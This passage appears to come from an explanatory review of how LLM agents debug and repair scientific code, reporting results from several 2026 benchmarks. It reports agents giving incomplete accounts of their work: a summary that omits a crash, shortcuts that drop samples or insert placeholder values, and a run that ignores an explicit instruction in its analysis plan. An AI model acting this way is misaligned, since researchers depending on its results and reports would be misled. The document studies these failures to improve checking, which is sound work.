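One published run by GPT-4o shows how this can go unnoticed. The missing function was a penalty that discourages an image classifier from relying on pixels outside the object. The first run stopped with a `RuntimeError` because one array was on the graphics card and another on the main processor. The traceback showed the failing line and the two locations, and the agent fixed the error by adding one line. The next run finished, and the agent copied the three requested numbers into its answer.

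For the first experiment, the log also showed that the classifier had found no objects. The new function might have been wrong, but a correct one could easily have produced the same log, because the benchmark trained on only ten images for a single pass to save time. The agent did not compare its function with the formula in the paper, which was the only check still available.

GPT-4o's success rate rose from 35.3% to 48.2% when it made five attempts at each task and an examiner with the right answers picked the best one. The gain was smaller when a model had to pick the best attempt itself, as an agent must when it has no reference result.

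### A version conflict and a missing variable

The studies so far ask an agent to recover a known result. In a replication, researchers test a published claim on new data, so the right answer may be that the claim fails. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 39 such tests in the social and behavioral sciences. For each one, human researchers registered criteria in advance and then ran the replication. The claim met the criteria in 20 cases and failed them in 19. An agent has to find the new data, plan the analysis, get the code to run, and decide whether the claim meets the criteria. The benchmark supplies the data for the later stages, so a poor search does not affect them.

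Nguyen and colleagues published two of their agent's repairs in detail, and the two error messages led to very different outcomes.

In the first, GPT-4o tried to build a container with version 1.7.1 of SciPy, a library for scientific computing. The build failed because that version did not work with the container's version of Python. The installer's log showed which package and version it could not find, and the agent found a version that would work, 1.7.3, in the same log. It changed one line of the configuration file and rebuilt the container, and the analysis ran. The log included alternatives as well as the fault, and this kind of feedback helped most in Ray and Goyal's text games.

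In the second case, the agent was translating an R script into Python. The R script loaded its data from `data_clean_5pct.rds`. The agent read the script, but its translation called the data `data_clean` and never loaded it, with a comment that assumed the data was already there. Sixteen steps later, Python stopped with the error `name 'data_clean' is not defined`. The agent correctly concluded that it had forgotten to load the data, but it added a line to read `data_clean.rds` instead of `data_clean_5pct.rds`.

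The error message was accurate, but the agent had made up the name in it and seems to have guessed the file `data_clean.rds` from that name. The file existed in the folder, so the script ran to the end and the agent drew the wrong conclusion about the claim. To find the right file, the agent needed to look again at the R script. If `data_clean.rds` had not existed, Python would have raised another error, and the agent would probably have listed the folder and found the mistake.

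The overall results show the same gap between code that runs and code that gives the right results. The table uses the setting in which agents translated all non-Python code into Python. The runtime error counts cover 19 of the studies and are approximate because a script took them from the logs. The execution score is GPT-4o's grade for each run on setting up, debugging and documenting the code.

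| Model | Runtime errors | Execution score (out of 100) | Verdicts that matched the human team's, of 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 193 | 80.5 | 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 78 | 69.1 | 19 |
| o3 | 35 | 95.2 | 26 |
| GPT-5 | 38 | 95.1 | 30 |

An agent that always gave the same verdict would have matched the human team on 19 or 20 claims. o3 made over 80% fewer runtime errors than GPT-4o but got only two more verdicts right. GPT-5 made about as many runtime errors as o3 and got four more verdicts right. Some wrong verdicts came from misreading correct output, so not all of them were due to faulty repairs.

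Nguyen and colleagues warn that translating code can lose information, as the missing data file shows, but translation also avoided many installation problems. All three models they tested got better execution scores with translated code than with code in its original language, and their verdicts agreed more often with the human ones. On average, the benefit of the extra runs that finished seems to have outweighed the errors that translation introduced.

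### Repairs that change the data or the analysis

Loading the wrong file is one of several ways to stop a crash without fixing its cause. *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of long computational biology tasks, includes three related failures in the list that it uses to classify agents' work:

- The agent uses a materially different method from the one required, such as another type of statistical test.
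- The agent analyzes fewer samples or conditions than the task specified, and the reduced analysis runs successfully.
- The agent writes made-up, empty or placeholder values instead of results from the real data.

An agent can get past an error by changing the analysis. If a package will not install, the agent may be able to switch to a method that needs only packages already installed. If one sample has a corrupt file, the agent can remove the error by leaving that sample out. The GESIS agents were instructed to avoid a similar shortcut by writing a missing function instead of commenting out the lines that needed it.

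Replacing part of an analysis can also be legitimate. In *RECLAIM*, one agent encountered two packages that would not build. For one paper, it rebuilt the package from source. When the paper's scoring program then ran out of memory, the agent rewrote it and checked the new version against the original. For another paper, it replaced the package with a port (a version rewritten for a different system) but did not validate the port, and the benchmark's auditor disqualified the result. According to *RECLAIM*, agents that succeeded usually ran the paper's own main program, and if they patched it, they disclosed the patch and showed that it did not affect the calculation under test.

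Disclosing repairs matters because a reader who sees only the final script cannot tell which lines were changed. In a study of clinical data, an agent's script crashed because it treated an eyesight measurement as categorical instead of numeric. The agent's summary described the results of a corrected rerun without mentioning the crash, so the summary no longer matched the script.

### A clinical analysis written 18 times

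Unlike the other studies in this section, *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) did not give the agent the published script. The agent had to write the analysis again from the data, and the team, from University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital, used the published script and its output as the reference.

The data covered 12 years of treatment in 7,802 eyes with a disease that damages central vision. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a chatbot, in Claude Code, and in Cowork, a more autonomous mode. In nine runs, it received the three outcomes to study, then wrote and carried out its own analysis plan. In another nine, the team gave it a plan based on the published methods. One of the 18 runs failed completely, and the other 17 produced results.

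For the first outcome, the reference analysis included 5,978 eyes. In seven of the nine runs where the agent planned the analysis itself, it included only 5,794, because it excluded eyes exactly at a cutoff that should have included them. R raised no error, since both versions of the comparison are valid code. Running the analysis several times and comparing the results, as Esmail and colleagues recommend for CoLLM, would have given little reason to doubt the number, because all six runs in the chatbot and Claude Code got 5,794.

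The detailed plan fixed this problem in seven of the eight runs that finished, but another appeared. The analysis used a Cox model, which estimates how much each variable multiplies the rate at which patients reach an outcome, a figure called the hazard ratio. In the reference analysis, starting with five more letters on the eye chart multiplied the rate of reaching good vision by 1.434. The plan told the agent to leave the number of injections out of the model and explained why. The agent often included it anyway, and in four of the eight runs the hazard ratio came out between 1.219 and 1.264, 12% to 15% too low.

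One of these four runs had a more serious fault. The agent used Python instead of R and divided the patients' follow-up time into 83,088 intervals, compared with 35,949 in the reference. This raised the model's concordance, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, from 0.749 to 0.867. Without the reference, a researcher would probably have thought the model was better. The run also reversed the effect of baseline vision on another outcome, which the agent described in its summary as a paradox instead of a possible error.

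Checking only the main results would have missed most of this. The median times to each outcome were almost identical in all 17 runs (2.03 or 2.04 years for the first outcome, for example), even in the runs missing 184 eyes. The GESIS experiment required each output to match as a whole, but a researcher who checks one headline number might choose one that the error does not affect.

The model may also have memorized the published results. When the team asked it about the study without giving it any files, it produced the published figures of 5,978 eyes and a hazard ratio of 1.43. In its runs, it still reported 5,794 eyes and did not comment on the difference. It was therefore probably not copying results from memory, but it also did not check its results against the figures it could recall.

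This pilot study tested one agent on one dataset, which people had already cleaned. The team also found that, in the reference analysis, several variables violated an assumption of the Cox model and the original script ignored the link between two eyes of the same patient. The agent repeated these flaws and ran no checks of its own in the original runs. When the team later asked for checks, the agent wrote and ran the standard test for that assumption of the Cox model in 17 of 18 runs.

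### Turning a wrong step into an error message

In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) tried to give the loop something to react to in such cases. They first examined runs by an existing data analysis agent, DS-STAR, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. Of the 580 runs that scored zero, 405 (69.8%) returned a normal-looking answer, even though DS-STAR repeatedly checks its own work.

Their alternative, RADAR, makes the agent state each step in a fixed form, such as loading a table, inspecting a column or running a query. The software records each step's result and checks later steps against these records. Suppose an agent tries to put two top-five rankings side by side without specifying how to match the rows. An ordinary database pairs each row in one ranking with each row in the other and returns a neat table of 25 rows. RADAR rejects the step before it runs and requests a rule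 for matching the rows.

Another check catches filters that select a value that does not exist. If an agent asks for rows where the country is "United States" but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada", an ordinary query returns an empty result without an error. RADAR rejects it, but only if it knows that it has seen every value in the column. Let $L$ be the list of values that an earlier inspection returned, $d$ the number of distinct values in the column, and $\tau$ the longest list that RADAR will collect. The list counts as complete if

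$$0 < d \le \tau \quad \text{and} \quad |L| = |\text{set}(L)| = d$$

which means that the list has no repeats and is as long as the number of distinct values. If the agent has seen only the first few rows, a missing value proves nothing, and RADAR lets the query run.

RADAR and DS-STAR both used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with at most 25 rounds of decisions per task. Silent errors fell from 405 with DS-STAR to 289 with RADAR, and runs that delivered no answer fell from 84 to 24. RADAR's checks and its more careful method for finding and reading files both contributed, since performance got worse when Yan and colleagues switched off either one. RADAR did slightly worse than DS-STAR on the easy tasks of one benchmark.

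The improvement depended on the kind of error. Among runs that delivered an answer, wrong transformations of the data, such as the 25-row table, fell from 12.4% to 3.7%. Errors in choosing which data to use, such as loading `data_clean.rds`, fell only from 17.6% to 15.6% and remained the most common kind. A runtime can detect that a column does not contain a value, but it raises no error when an agent loads the wrong file if that file exists and has all the expected columns.

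## Numerical solvers checked against a known answer

RADAR rejects steps that break a rule, but a numerical program can follow every rule and still compute the wrong number. For small problems, a slow but trusted method can often compute the correct answer. The harness can then compare the two results and treat a mismatch as a failure, which starts another repair round just as a crash does.

Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?*, built a repair loop of this kind called Q-SAGE. Its models write programs that use quantum computing methods to solve physics and chemistry problems. Physicists hope to use quantum computers for systems that are too complex for ordinary machines, but Baresi and colleagues ran their experiments on an ordinary machine with 48 processors.

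### The Q-SAGE loop

1. The model receives a prompt with the problem, the library versions and the output format. For the hardest problems, the prompt can also list the steps of the calculation.
2. The harness runs the model's program with a time limit of 300 seconds, or 3,000 for the most demanding family of problems.
3. The harness also runs a conventional ("classical") solver on the same problem to get the reference result.
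4. A verifier compares the two numbers. If they agree within the tolerance, the run ends in success.
5. Otherwise the model receives the error message or its own wrong number, along with the whole conversation so far, and writes a new version. The run ends after ten programs.

Baresi and colleagues count the first program as round 1, so their success@1 is the share of runs that were correct before any repair. Arimbur calls this success@0 in the experiment on short problems.

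The table describes the five problem families and gives the success rates, averaged over all models and both kinds of feedback.

| Family | The problem in plain terms | Success@1 | Success@5 | Success@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transverse-field Ising model | Find the lowest energy of tiny magnets that affect their neighbors in a sideways magnetic field | 29.5% | 78.5% | 88% |
| MaxCut | Split a network into two groups so that the links between them have the largest total weight | 25.3% | 80.3% | 90.5% |
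| Molecular electronic structure | Find the lowest energy of the electrons in a hydrogen molecule | 12.8% | 26.3% | 29% |
| Schwinger model | Follow charged particles and their field over time in a simplified one-dimensional world | 0.5% | 5.5% | 9% |
| Fermi-Hubbard model | Find the lowest energy of electrons that hop around a crystal and repel each other | 0% | 0.5% | 2.8% |

The five models were DeepSeek-V3.2, gpt-oss-120b, two Qwen3-Coder models (with 480 and 80 billion parameters) and GPT-5.2, all released between August 2025 and February 2026. Each family had four instances, which differed only in their parameters, such as the number of magnets or the distance between the two hydrogen atoms. Every model attempted every instance ten times with each of two feedback prompts. That makes 400 runs per family, so the 2.8% for Fermi-Hubbard is 11 successful runs.

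Baresi and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes within five rounds, much as it did on general code. The rates also show that later rounds helped more in the easy families. In the Ising family, the first four repairs fixed about 70% of the runs that started with a wrong program, and the next five fixed 44% of those still failing. In the molecular family, those shares were 15% and 4%.

The hard families needed more steps to translate the physics into operations on qubits. For example, electrons obey different rules from qubits, so the program has to convert the description of the electrons into one for qubits. A sign error in this conversion changes the computed energy without stopping the program.

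### Reading the failure counts

Baresi and colleagues sorted the failed rounds into causes with simple rules, most of which search the error text for keywords.

| Cause | What happened | What the rule looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical error | The program ran, but its number was wrong | No keywords; the verifier detects it |
| Timeout | The program exceeded the time limit | No keywords; the harness detects it |
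| Library API misuse | The program called a library incorrectly | "unexpected keyword argument", "missing required positional argument", TypeError, AttributeError, errors from the quantum library Qiskit |
| Version or dependency issue | A package was missing or incompatible | "cannot import name", "no module named", ImportError, ModuleNotFoundError |
| Type or data structure error | The program used unsuitable types or structures | "unsupported operand type", "invalid value", KeyError, ValueError |
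| Code generation error | The reply was not valid code | "name is not defined", "invalid syntax", NameError, SyntaxError, IndentationError |

The classification rules overlap. The traceback from the kinetic energy script at the start ends with `TypeError: unsupported operand type(s)`, which matches the keywords for both API misuse and type errors, so its class depends on which rule runs first. Similarly, an outdated use of `numpy.trapz` counts as API misuse or a dependency issue depending on how the script imports the function. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous messages can lead to misclassification.

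The percentages also mostly describe the runs that got stuck, because they are based on counts of rounds and a run stops once it succeeds. Each model had at most 800 rounds per family (80 runs of up to ten rounds). A run that succeeds in its third round adds two failures, while one that never succeeds adds ten, even if it hits the same error every time.

Success rates also varied widely between models. On the molecular family, GPT-5.2 had only 43 failed rounds, so at most four of its 80 runs can have failed all ten rounds. Its success@10 was therefore at least 95%. The average across all five models was 29%, so the other four must have succeeded in only about 12% of their runs. GPT-5.2 had similarly few failed rounds on the Ising and MaxCut families, but 670 on Schwinger and 762 on Fermi-Hubbard.

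Adding up the five families gives this picture for each model:

| Model | Failed rounds | Wrong number | Timeout | API misuse | Dependency issue | Code generation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2,983 | 4% | 11% | 4% | 5% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2,794 | 19% | 25% | 27% | 13% | 9% |
| Qwen3-Coder, 480 billion | 2,592 | 42% | 5% | 22% | 23% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, 80 billion | 3,019 | 22% | 9% | 26% | 19% | 14% |
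| GPT-5.2 | 1,562 | 36% | 44% | 8% | 1% | 0% |

(The remaining failures were type errors and uncommon errors.)

API misuse and dependency issues account for 40% to 46% of the failures of three of the open models, but only 9% of GPT-5.2's. Timeouts and wrong numbers make up about 79% of GPT-5.2's failures. Its timeouts come mainly from the Fermi-Hubbard family, where they caused three quarters of its failed rounds. In every other family, GPT-5.2's most common failure was a wrong number.

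Most of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures occurred because it added explanations to its replies despite instructions to return only code, so the replies could not run as Python. A harness that extracted the code might have raised its scores considerably.

### From crashes to wrong numbers

Baresi and colleagues conclude that as models become larger and more capable, their failures shift from code that crashes to code that gives the wrong number. Their data support this only loosely. DeepSeek-V3.2 is the largest of the open models but produced runnable code least often, and the 480-billion-parameter Qwen had a higher share of wrong numbers than GPT-5.2. The evidence for a shift comes mainly from one strong model, though two other benchmarks also suggest it.

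*QuanBench+* (Slim, Hamieh and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 42 quantum programming tasks in each of three libraries. A model received the traceback after a crash, but only its own program and the original task after a wrong answer. With up to five repairs, GPT-5.1's success rate on Qiskit rose from 57.1% to 83.3%.

Across all models and libraries, failures fell from 977 to 665. The number of wrong answers fell by about 22%, from roughly 456 to 355, while missing methods and syntax errors each fell by about 78%. Repair removes failures with informative messages fastest, so the share of failures that were wrong answers grew from 46.7% to 53.4%.

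Some of that improvement came from having more attempts rather than from the feedback. Averaged over the twelve models and three libraries, 35% of first programs were correct, and repair raised this to 53%. In a separate test without feedback, the models wrote five independent programs per task, and at least one was correct in 50% of cases. The repair loop allowed six attempts, so the messages may have added little on average.

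*PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) tests solvers for partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as heat or pressure vary in space and time. A program must first run, then come close enough to a reference solution (usually within ten times the error of a baseline solver), and finally finish within three times the baseline's running time. With the library DOLFINx, DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 4.2% of the problems, and almost all its failures were programs that did not run. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 54.1% with DOLFINx but 32.4% with another library, Firedrake, where 40.2% of its programs ran but were not accurate enough.

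The benchmark also includes a short repair experiment, in which GPT-5.4 could submit up to three programs per problem. After a failure it saw error messages or the stage that had failed, but never the reference solution. Its pass rate rose from 46.0% to 59.8% with DOLFINx, from 38.0% to 43.7% with Firedrake, and from 19.2% to 26.8% with deal.II, a C++ library. *PDEAgent-Bench* attributes the gains mainly to fixing implementation errors, while errors in the mathematical formulation were harder to repair.

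### Does it help to know the expected number?

Baresi and colleagues compared a feedback prompt that gave the model only the outcome of its last program with one that also gave it the reference result. They found no significant difference between the two, and suggest that developers could reach correct solutions in a few rounds without a trusted answer.

The first of two problems with this conclusion is that both prompts depended on the reference result. Even when the model did not see that result, the verifier had used it to decide that the number was wrong, and asking for another correction told the model so. The verifier also decided when to stop. A developer without a reference would have a series of programs that print different numbers and no way of knowing which was correct.

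The other problem is the small sample. Baresi and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the values from two groups together and asks whether one group ranks higher. Their published p-values for early against late rounds are consistent with a test on four values per group, one success rate for each instance. If a model solves no instances in round 1 and sometimes solves one of the four by round 10, the test gives a p-value of 0.45. The p-value is 0.19 if it sometimes solves two and 0.07 if it sometimes solves three. These values recur in the published results.

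So a model could go from never solving three of the four instances to sometimes solving them, and the improvement would still not be significant at the usual 5% level. With four values on each side, practically every value in one group has to exceed every value in the other to reach significance. If Baresi and colleagues compared the two prompts in the same way, only a very large difference could have been significant. Many cases also left little room for a difference, since GPT-5.2 solved nearly everything in three families and most models solved nothing in the hardest one.

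Running each instance ten times shows how much a model's answers vary on one problem, but it doesn't make up for the small number of problems. All four molecular instances are the same hydrogen molecule with its atoms at different distances, so the family's 29% is weak evidence about other molecules. Instances also have to be small enough for classical solvers to compute the reference result, because the computation those solvers need grows exponentially with problem size.

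The expected number may still add little. It shows the size of the error but not the faulty step, and a wrong energy can come from almost anywhere in the program. It also carries a risk, because the verifier compares only the final output and would pass a program that just printed the expected number.

Repair also took time. Reaching the first correct program took significantly longer than one round in every family, as expected, since the total includes that round. A Fermi-Hubbard run that uses its full time limit in all ten rounds takes more than eight hours.

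### When the known answer is wrong

A loop like Q-SAGE depends on correct reference results. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SciCode-Verified*, examined the reference answers in SciCode, a widely used benchmark of research-level programming problems from the natural sciences and mathematics. Each problem is a series of smaller steps, and a model solves it only if every step passes its tests.

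Their review of 65 test problems found 263 defects, of which 192 caused the tests to reject correct solutions. These affected 58 of the 64 problems they could repair. The defects included wrong reference values, tolerances that were too tight, and conventions not stated in the task. In one problem, the program splits a matrix into two factors. The last column of one factor and the last entry of the other can both switch sign without changing the product, so two answers are correct, but the test accepted only one.

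After the corrections, twelve models passed 84% to 98% of the steps, up from 45% to 60%. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 58.2% to 98.3%. Finding most of these defects required specialist knowledge of the physics or mathematics.

Hu and colleagues tested single attempts, but in a repair loop such defects would also make the model spend its budget revising correct programs.

### Checks instead of answers

A new research problem usually has no known answer, but its solution must often meet known requirements. For example, the temperature at the edge of a plate must equal the prescribed value, or fluid must not appear from nowhere. *Rules to Tools* (Ning, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns such requirements into small programs that an agent can run on its current code. Each program returns a measurement or an error report, but not the solution.

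For an equation of the form $Lu = f$, where $u$ is the unknown quantity and $L$ the operation that the equation applies to it, the check puts the program's solution back into the equation and measures how badly the two sides disagree:

$$r_h(u) = \frac{\|L_h u - f\|}{\|L_h u\| + \|f\| + 10^{-12}}$$

Here $L_h$ is an approximation of $L$ on the program's grid, and the tiny constant prevents division by zero. A value near 0 means the solution satisfies the equation, and a value near 1 means the two sides differ greatly. The approximation has its own error, so the check returns only the number, not a pass or fail.

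SciCode problem 12 shows how checking against a known answer turns a silent failure into something like an error message. The program calculates the wavefunction of an electron in an atom, which must fall to zero at the outer edge. The first check returned a boundary value of 1.0 instead of 0, and an outward slope of +0.6455 where the slope should be negative. After the agent revised the function that integrates inward from the edge, the next check returned 0.0 and a slope of −0.01394, and the program passed all 14 steps of the final test. Two agents without the check also repaired this program, so the example shows how the check works but is not evidence that it helps.

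The main experiment compared two groups of agents under nearly identical conditions, except that only the tool group could call the finished checks. All the agents ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, started from the same faulty programs, and could run Python. They also had the written requirements, including the test inputs and tolerances. Each agent could save three revisions within limits on tokens and computing time, and a separate test graded the final program.

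| Programs to repair | Tasks | Written rules only | With prepared checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode, first new set | 8 | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| SciCode, second new set | 7 | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| SciCode, earlier set | 12 | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| SciCode, tasks used while developing the checks | 5 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Partial differential equations | 12 | 23 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

On the two new sets together, agents with checks repaired 29 of 30 programs and agents without them repaired 26. The checks did better on three tasks, the written rules did better on one, and the two tied on eleven (sign test, p = 0.625). On the first set alone, the checks were 12.5 percentage points ahead, with a 95% interval from 12.5 points behind to almost 44 points ahead. On the earlier set, the two tied. The largest gain, from 3 to 7 repairs, came on tasks that Ning and colleagues had already seen while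 developing the checks.

Repairs also succeeded more often with the checks on seven further fluid-flow tasks (21 of 28, against 16 without them). But Ning and colleagues note that their selection of tasks favors the tool group, because they chose ones the model had failed to repair from written feedback alone.

On the partial differential equations, the tool group produced 31% fewer tokens and used about the same computing time, presumably because the agents did not have to write their own checks. On the two new SciCode sets, it produced about 5% fewer tokens but used 87% more computing time (49 seconds per program instead of 26). Writing and validating the checks was probably a larger burden than the extra computing time, but Ning and colleagues didn't record how long that work took.

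### What the checks missed

All 15 starting programs in the two new SciCode sets were wrong, but the checks initially found a violation in only three of them. On those three tasks, the tool group repaired six of six programs and the other group repaired five of six. On the other twelve tasks, the tool group repaired 23 of 24 and the other group repaired 21 of 24. Most of the tool group's small lead therefore came from tasks where the checks initially found no violation.

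Task 77, a simulation of moving molecules, contributed the most. Its starting program passed all five checks. Both agents with the checks repaired it and both agents without them failed, but the successful agents found the faults with ordinary Python. They corrected the pressure calculation and the rule that moves a particle leaving the box to the opposite side. Two other agents received the checker's first report but not the checker, and both failed. With two attempts per condition, the difference in results could easily be chance, or having the checks may have encouraged the agents to test more.

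Ning and colleagues had also planted seven faults to validate the checks for the second set. The checks caught all seven, but only one of the seven faults the model had made itself. Each planted fault targeted a particular check, so catching them shows that the checks work but not that they cover the mistakes a model makes.

Checking the whole equation covers more, as Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* using MOOSE, an engineering simulation platform. A MOOSE input file lists the terms of the equation one by one, so software can work out which problem the file describes and compare it with the requested one. Song and colleagues tested their verifier on altered versions of expert-written files. It accepted all 962 harmless rewrites and flagged 1,286 of 1,313 changes to the physics. It neither flagged nor accepted the other 27.

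They then had models write input files for 220 simulation requests. Depending on the model, between 41% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 60% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) of the files that ran described a different problem from the requested one. In a later comparison, where models first wrote down their understanding of the request, the rate was 68% for GPT-6 Sol and 30% for GPT-6.1 Terra. Song and colleagues could compare 63 of these mismatched files with the reference solution, and 56 gave results more than 1% off. Among files that passed every check, 6 of 48 did.

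The verifier's report was only as useful for repair as the specification behind it. In practice nobody has an expert version of the request, so the verifier compared the file with the model's own reading of it. Song and colleagues scored each file from 0 to 1 by how much of the requested problem it contained. A single repair based on the report lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.811 to 0.778, while asking it to check its own work left the score almost unchanged at 0.815. GPT-5.4 had misread some requests, and the report led it to change correct code to match the misreading. For GPT-6 Sol, repair based on the report scored 0.024 higher than the self-check.

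To test this explanation, Song and colleagues corrected the specifications step by step for three models that had done worse with the report. The disadvantage shrank at every step, and once they had fixed every error they could, the report gave an advantage of 0.012 to 0.047. A check can replace a missing error message, but someone still has to state the problem correctly, and even then the gains from one repair were modest.

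### Limits on the answer without knowing it

Some problems allow a much stronger check. Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, worked on the electrical impedance (resistance) between an electrode in contact with heart tissue and the ground. His checker uses two classical results from physics. Take any voltage field $v$ that is 1 volt on the electrode and 0 at the ground, and any current $F$ that carries 1 ampere without losing charge on the way. If $\sigma$ is the conductivity, the true impedance $Z$ satisfies

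$$\frac{1}{\int \sigma\,|\nabla v|^2} \;\le\; Z \;\le\; \int \frac{|F|^2}{\sigma}$$

The limits narrow as the fields become more accurate, but the true value always lies between them. The checker can therefore show that a claimed impedance is wrong even when the correct value is unknown.

Dovelos made five faulty versions of a correct program, each by changing one line. The true answer is about 93.95 ohms. Engineers commonly test such programs by repeating the calculation on finer grids to see whether the result settles. All five versions passed that test, because a program that solves the wrong equation can converge as smoothly as one that solves the right one.

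| One-line bug | Its impedance (ohms) | What the checker found |
|---|---|---|
| Top boundary insulated instead of grounded | 94.16 | Output breaks the specified boundary conditions |
| Only the bottom of the electrode carries the voltage | 390.9 | Output breaks the specified boundary conditions |
| Conductivities of blood and tissue swapped | 136.7 | Outside the limits of 88.62 to 93.98 |
| Weight for the circular geometry missing | 0.393 | Outside the limits of 40.34 to 93.98 |
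| Factor of 2π missing | 590.0 | Outside the limits of 93.90 to 93.98 |

The first bug is off by only 0.2%, so a reference result with a tolerance of 1% would have let it through.

Dovelos also tested three programs written by language models. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a correct one in 88 lines. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote two faulty ones. One never used the electrode's voltage in its equations and reported an impedance about a million times too small, though the result again converged on finer grids. The other failed to solve its equations and produced no valid numbers, but it exited with code 0, so a loop with PyFixer's stopping rule would have accepted it.

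The method has not yet been used in a repair loop, and Dovelos demonstrated it on one linear, time-independent problem. It is also unclear how an agent would use a verdict such as "outside the limits", which proves that there is an error but does not locate it.

### Detecting an error and finding its cause

Agents can also design their own diagnostics. In *Solver to System* (2026), Berman, Subramanian and colleagues took 32 textbook-style solvers for heat, waves and fluid flow and made a faulty version of each that still ran, for instance by flipping a sign. Two models judged whether each program was physically valid, first after reading the code and again after taking up to six actions, such as changing the simulation or analyzing its output.

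Running the code helped the weaker model most. Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning gained 9.3 percentage points in accuracy. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which already judged 93% of the programs correctly from the code alone, gained 1.9 points.

Berman and colleagues then had another language model check the agents' explanations of what was wrong in the programs they had recognized as faulty. Even with extended reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed every defect in 31% of these cases. It often noticed the effect of a flipped sign, such as a temperature that grew without limit, but attributed it to a different part of the code. An agent that repaired the program on that basis would edit the wrong lines. Gemini 3.7 Flash found at least one of the altered lines in every case. These were short programs for well-known equations, and many of the planted faults made the results diverge, which is easier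 to notice than an energy that is slightly too low.

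## Bugs in established simulation and research software

The solvers in the last section were mostly short programs for textbook problems. Research groups also depend on simulation codes that many people have extended over the years. Some have grown to around a hundred thousand lines. These codes can fail silently, so an agent may have to find the faulty line without an error message. It also has to restore the calculation the developers intended, including choices they never wrote down.

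In *ScienceIDE*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) built test environments from 27 scientific codebases and generated 2,812 tasks in them. They compared agents on ScienceIDE-Hard, a set of 85 hard tasks from five of the codebases.

| Code | What it simulates | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MITgcm | Ocean and atmosphere | 33 |
| PLUTO | Gas and plasma in space | 31 |
| LAPS | Plasma (electrically conducting gas) in a magnetic field | 11 |
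| Athena++ | Gas, magnetic fields and radiation in space | 9 |
| PHANTOM | Gas in space, represented by particles | 1 |

In 52 of the tasks, the agent has to repair a defect that Geng and colleagues planted in working code. In the other 33, it has to replace code that they removed. They chose the tasks partly by how much trouble a reference model had with them, so the success rates probably understate how well agents repair ordinary bugs.

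### How private checks grade a repair

Before accepting a repair task, Geng and colleagues ran the original code and the damaged version. Both ran to the end, but only the original passed the scientific checks. A clean exit therefore does not show that a repair worked, because the damaged code already exits cleanly.

Each check has fixed inputs, a set of outputs to compare, and a rule for passing. Geng and colleagues based the checks on the codes' own tests and example problems wherever they could. The reference result is the output of a fixed version of the original code. If $r$ is a reference value and $c$ is the value from the agent's version, the usual rule accepts $c$ if

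$$|c - r| \le a + \rho\,|r|$$

where $a$ is an absolute tolerance and $\rho$ a relative one. Every graded value has to pass. Suppose that $a$ is 0.01 and $\rho$ is 0.001. A temperature of 5,000 may then be off by up to 5.01, and a velocity of zero by up to 0.01. With a relative tolerance alone, the velocity would have to be exactly zero.

To measure how large harmless numerical differences can be, Geng and colleagues ran each check with its normal starting conditions and again with slightly altered ones. Where possible, they also tried a second build of the same source code. The person responsible for the environment then read the code, set the tolerance, and recorded which errors the tolerance should catch and why a correct program can meet it. The checks ignore anything that can differ between valid programs, such as the order in which particles are stored, the running time, or the number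 of steps.

Some simulations are too sensitive for a value-by-value comparison. In a turbulent flow, a tiny rounding difference can grow until two correct runs disagree almost everywhere. Checks for such simulations instead compare summary quantities, such as conserved totals, averages and distributions.

An agent can earn partial credit. If $s$ is the score of its version and $f$ the score of the damaged code, the credit for the repair is

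$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{s-f}{1-f}\right)$$

For example, a repair that raises the score from 0.6 to 0.8 earns 0.5. Only repairs with full credit count towards the success rates, and an agent also fails if it runs out of time or omits any required output.

The agent can read and compile the code and run simulations, so it gets compiler errors and crash messages, as in any repair loop. It never sees the reference results, and its work is evaluated only after submission.

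### Success rates within one hour

Geng and colleagues tested fifteen models, each in Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI. The agents had an hour per task and no hints about where to look. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 67.1% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 64.6%, OpenAI's Astra 63.1% and OpenAI's Sol 55.0%. The other eleven models each solved less than 40%. The order of the top three is uncertain because Fable had only one attempt per task and the margins of error for Opus and Astra overlap.

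All four of these models now have successors, which Geng and colleagues did not test. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon.

The time limit affected the ranking. This table shows the share of tasks that each of the top three had solved by two points in the hour:

| Model | After 20 minutes | After 60 minutes |
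|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.3% | 67.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Astra | 61.1% | 63.1% |

Astra was faster at the start. After ten minutes it had solved 49.6% of the tasks and Fable 25.9%, but Fable overtook it after about 31 minutes. Qwen3.8 Max, one of the models below 40%, gained 30.2 percentage points between the 20th and the 60th minute. These figures come from one-hour runs, so they are only a rough guide to shorter time limits, because an agent that knew it had 20 minutes might have worked differently.

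Astra took 9.4 minutes per task on average and cost about $3.56, while Fable took 16.8 minutes and cost $7.90. Most of Astra's failures must therefore have been repairs that it submitted, presumably as finished, with plenty of time left. Qwen, by contrast, ran out of time on 37.3% of its attempts. Claude Haiku never ran out of time, but on 74.9% of its attempts the result was no better than the damaged code. Across the fifteen models, those that took longer or wrote more were not more successful (rank correlations of −0.22 and 0.01).

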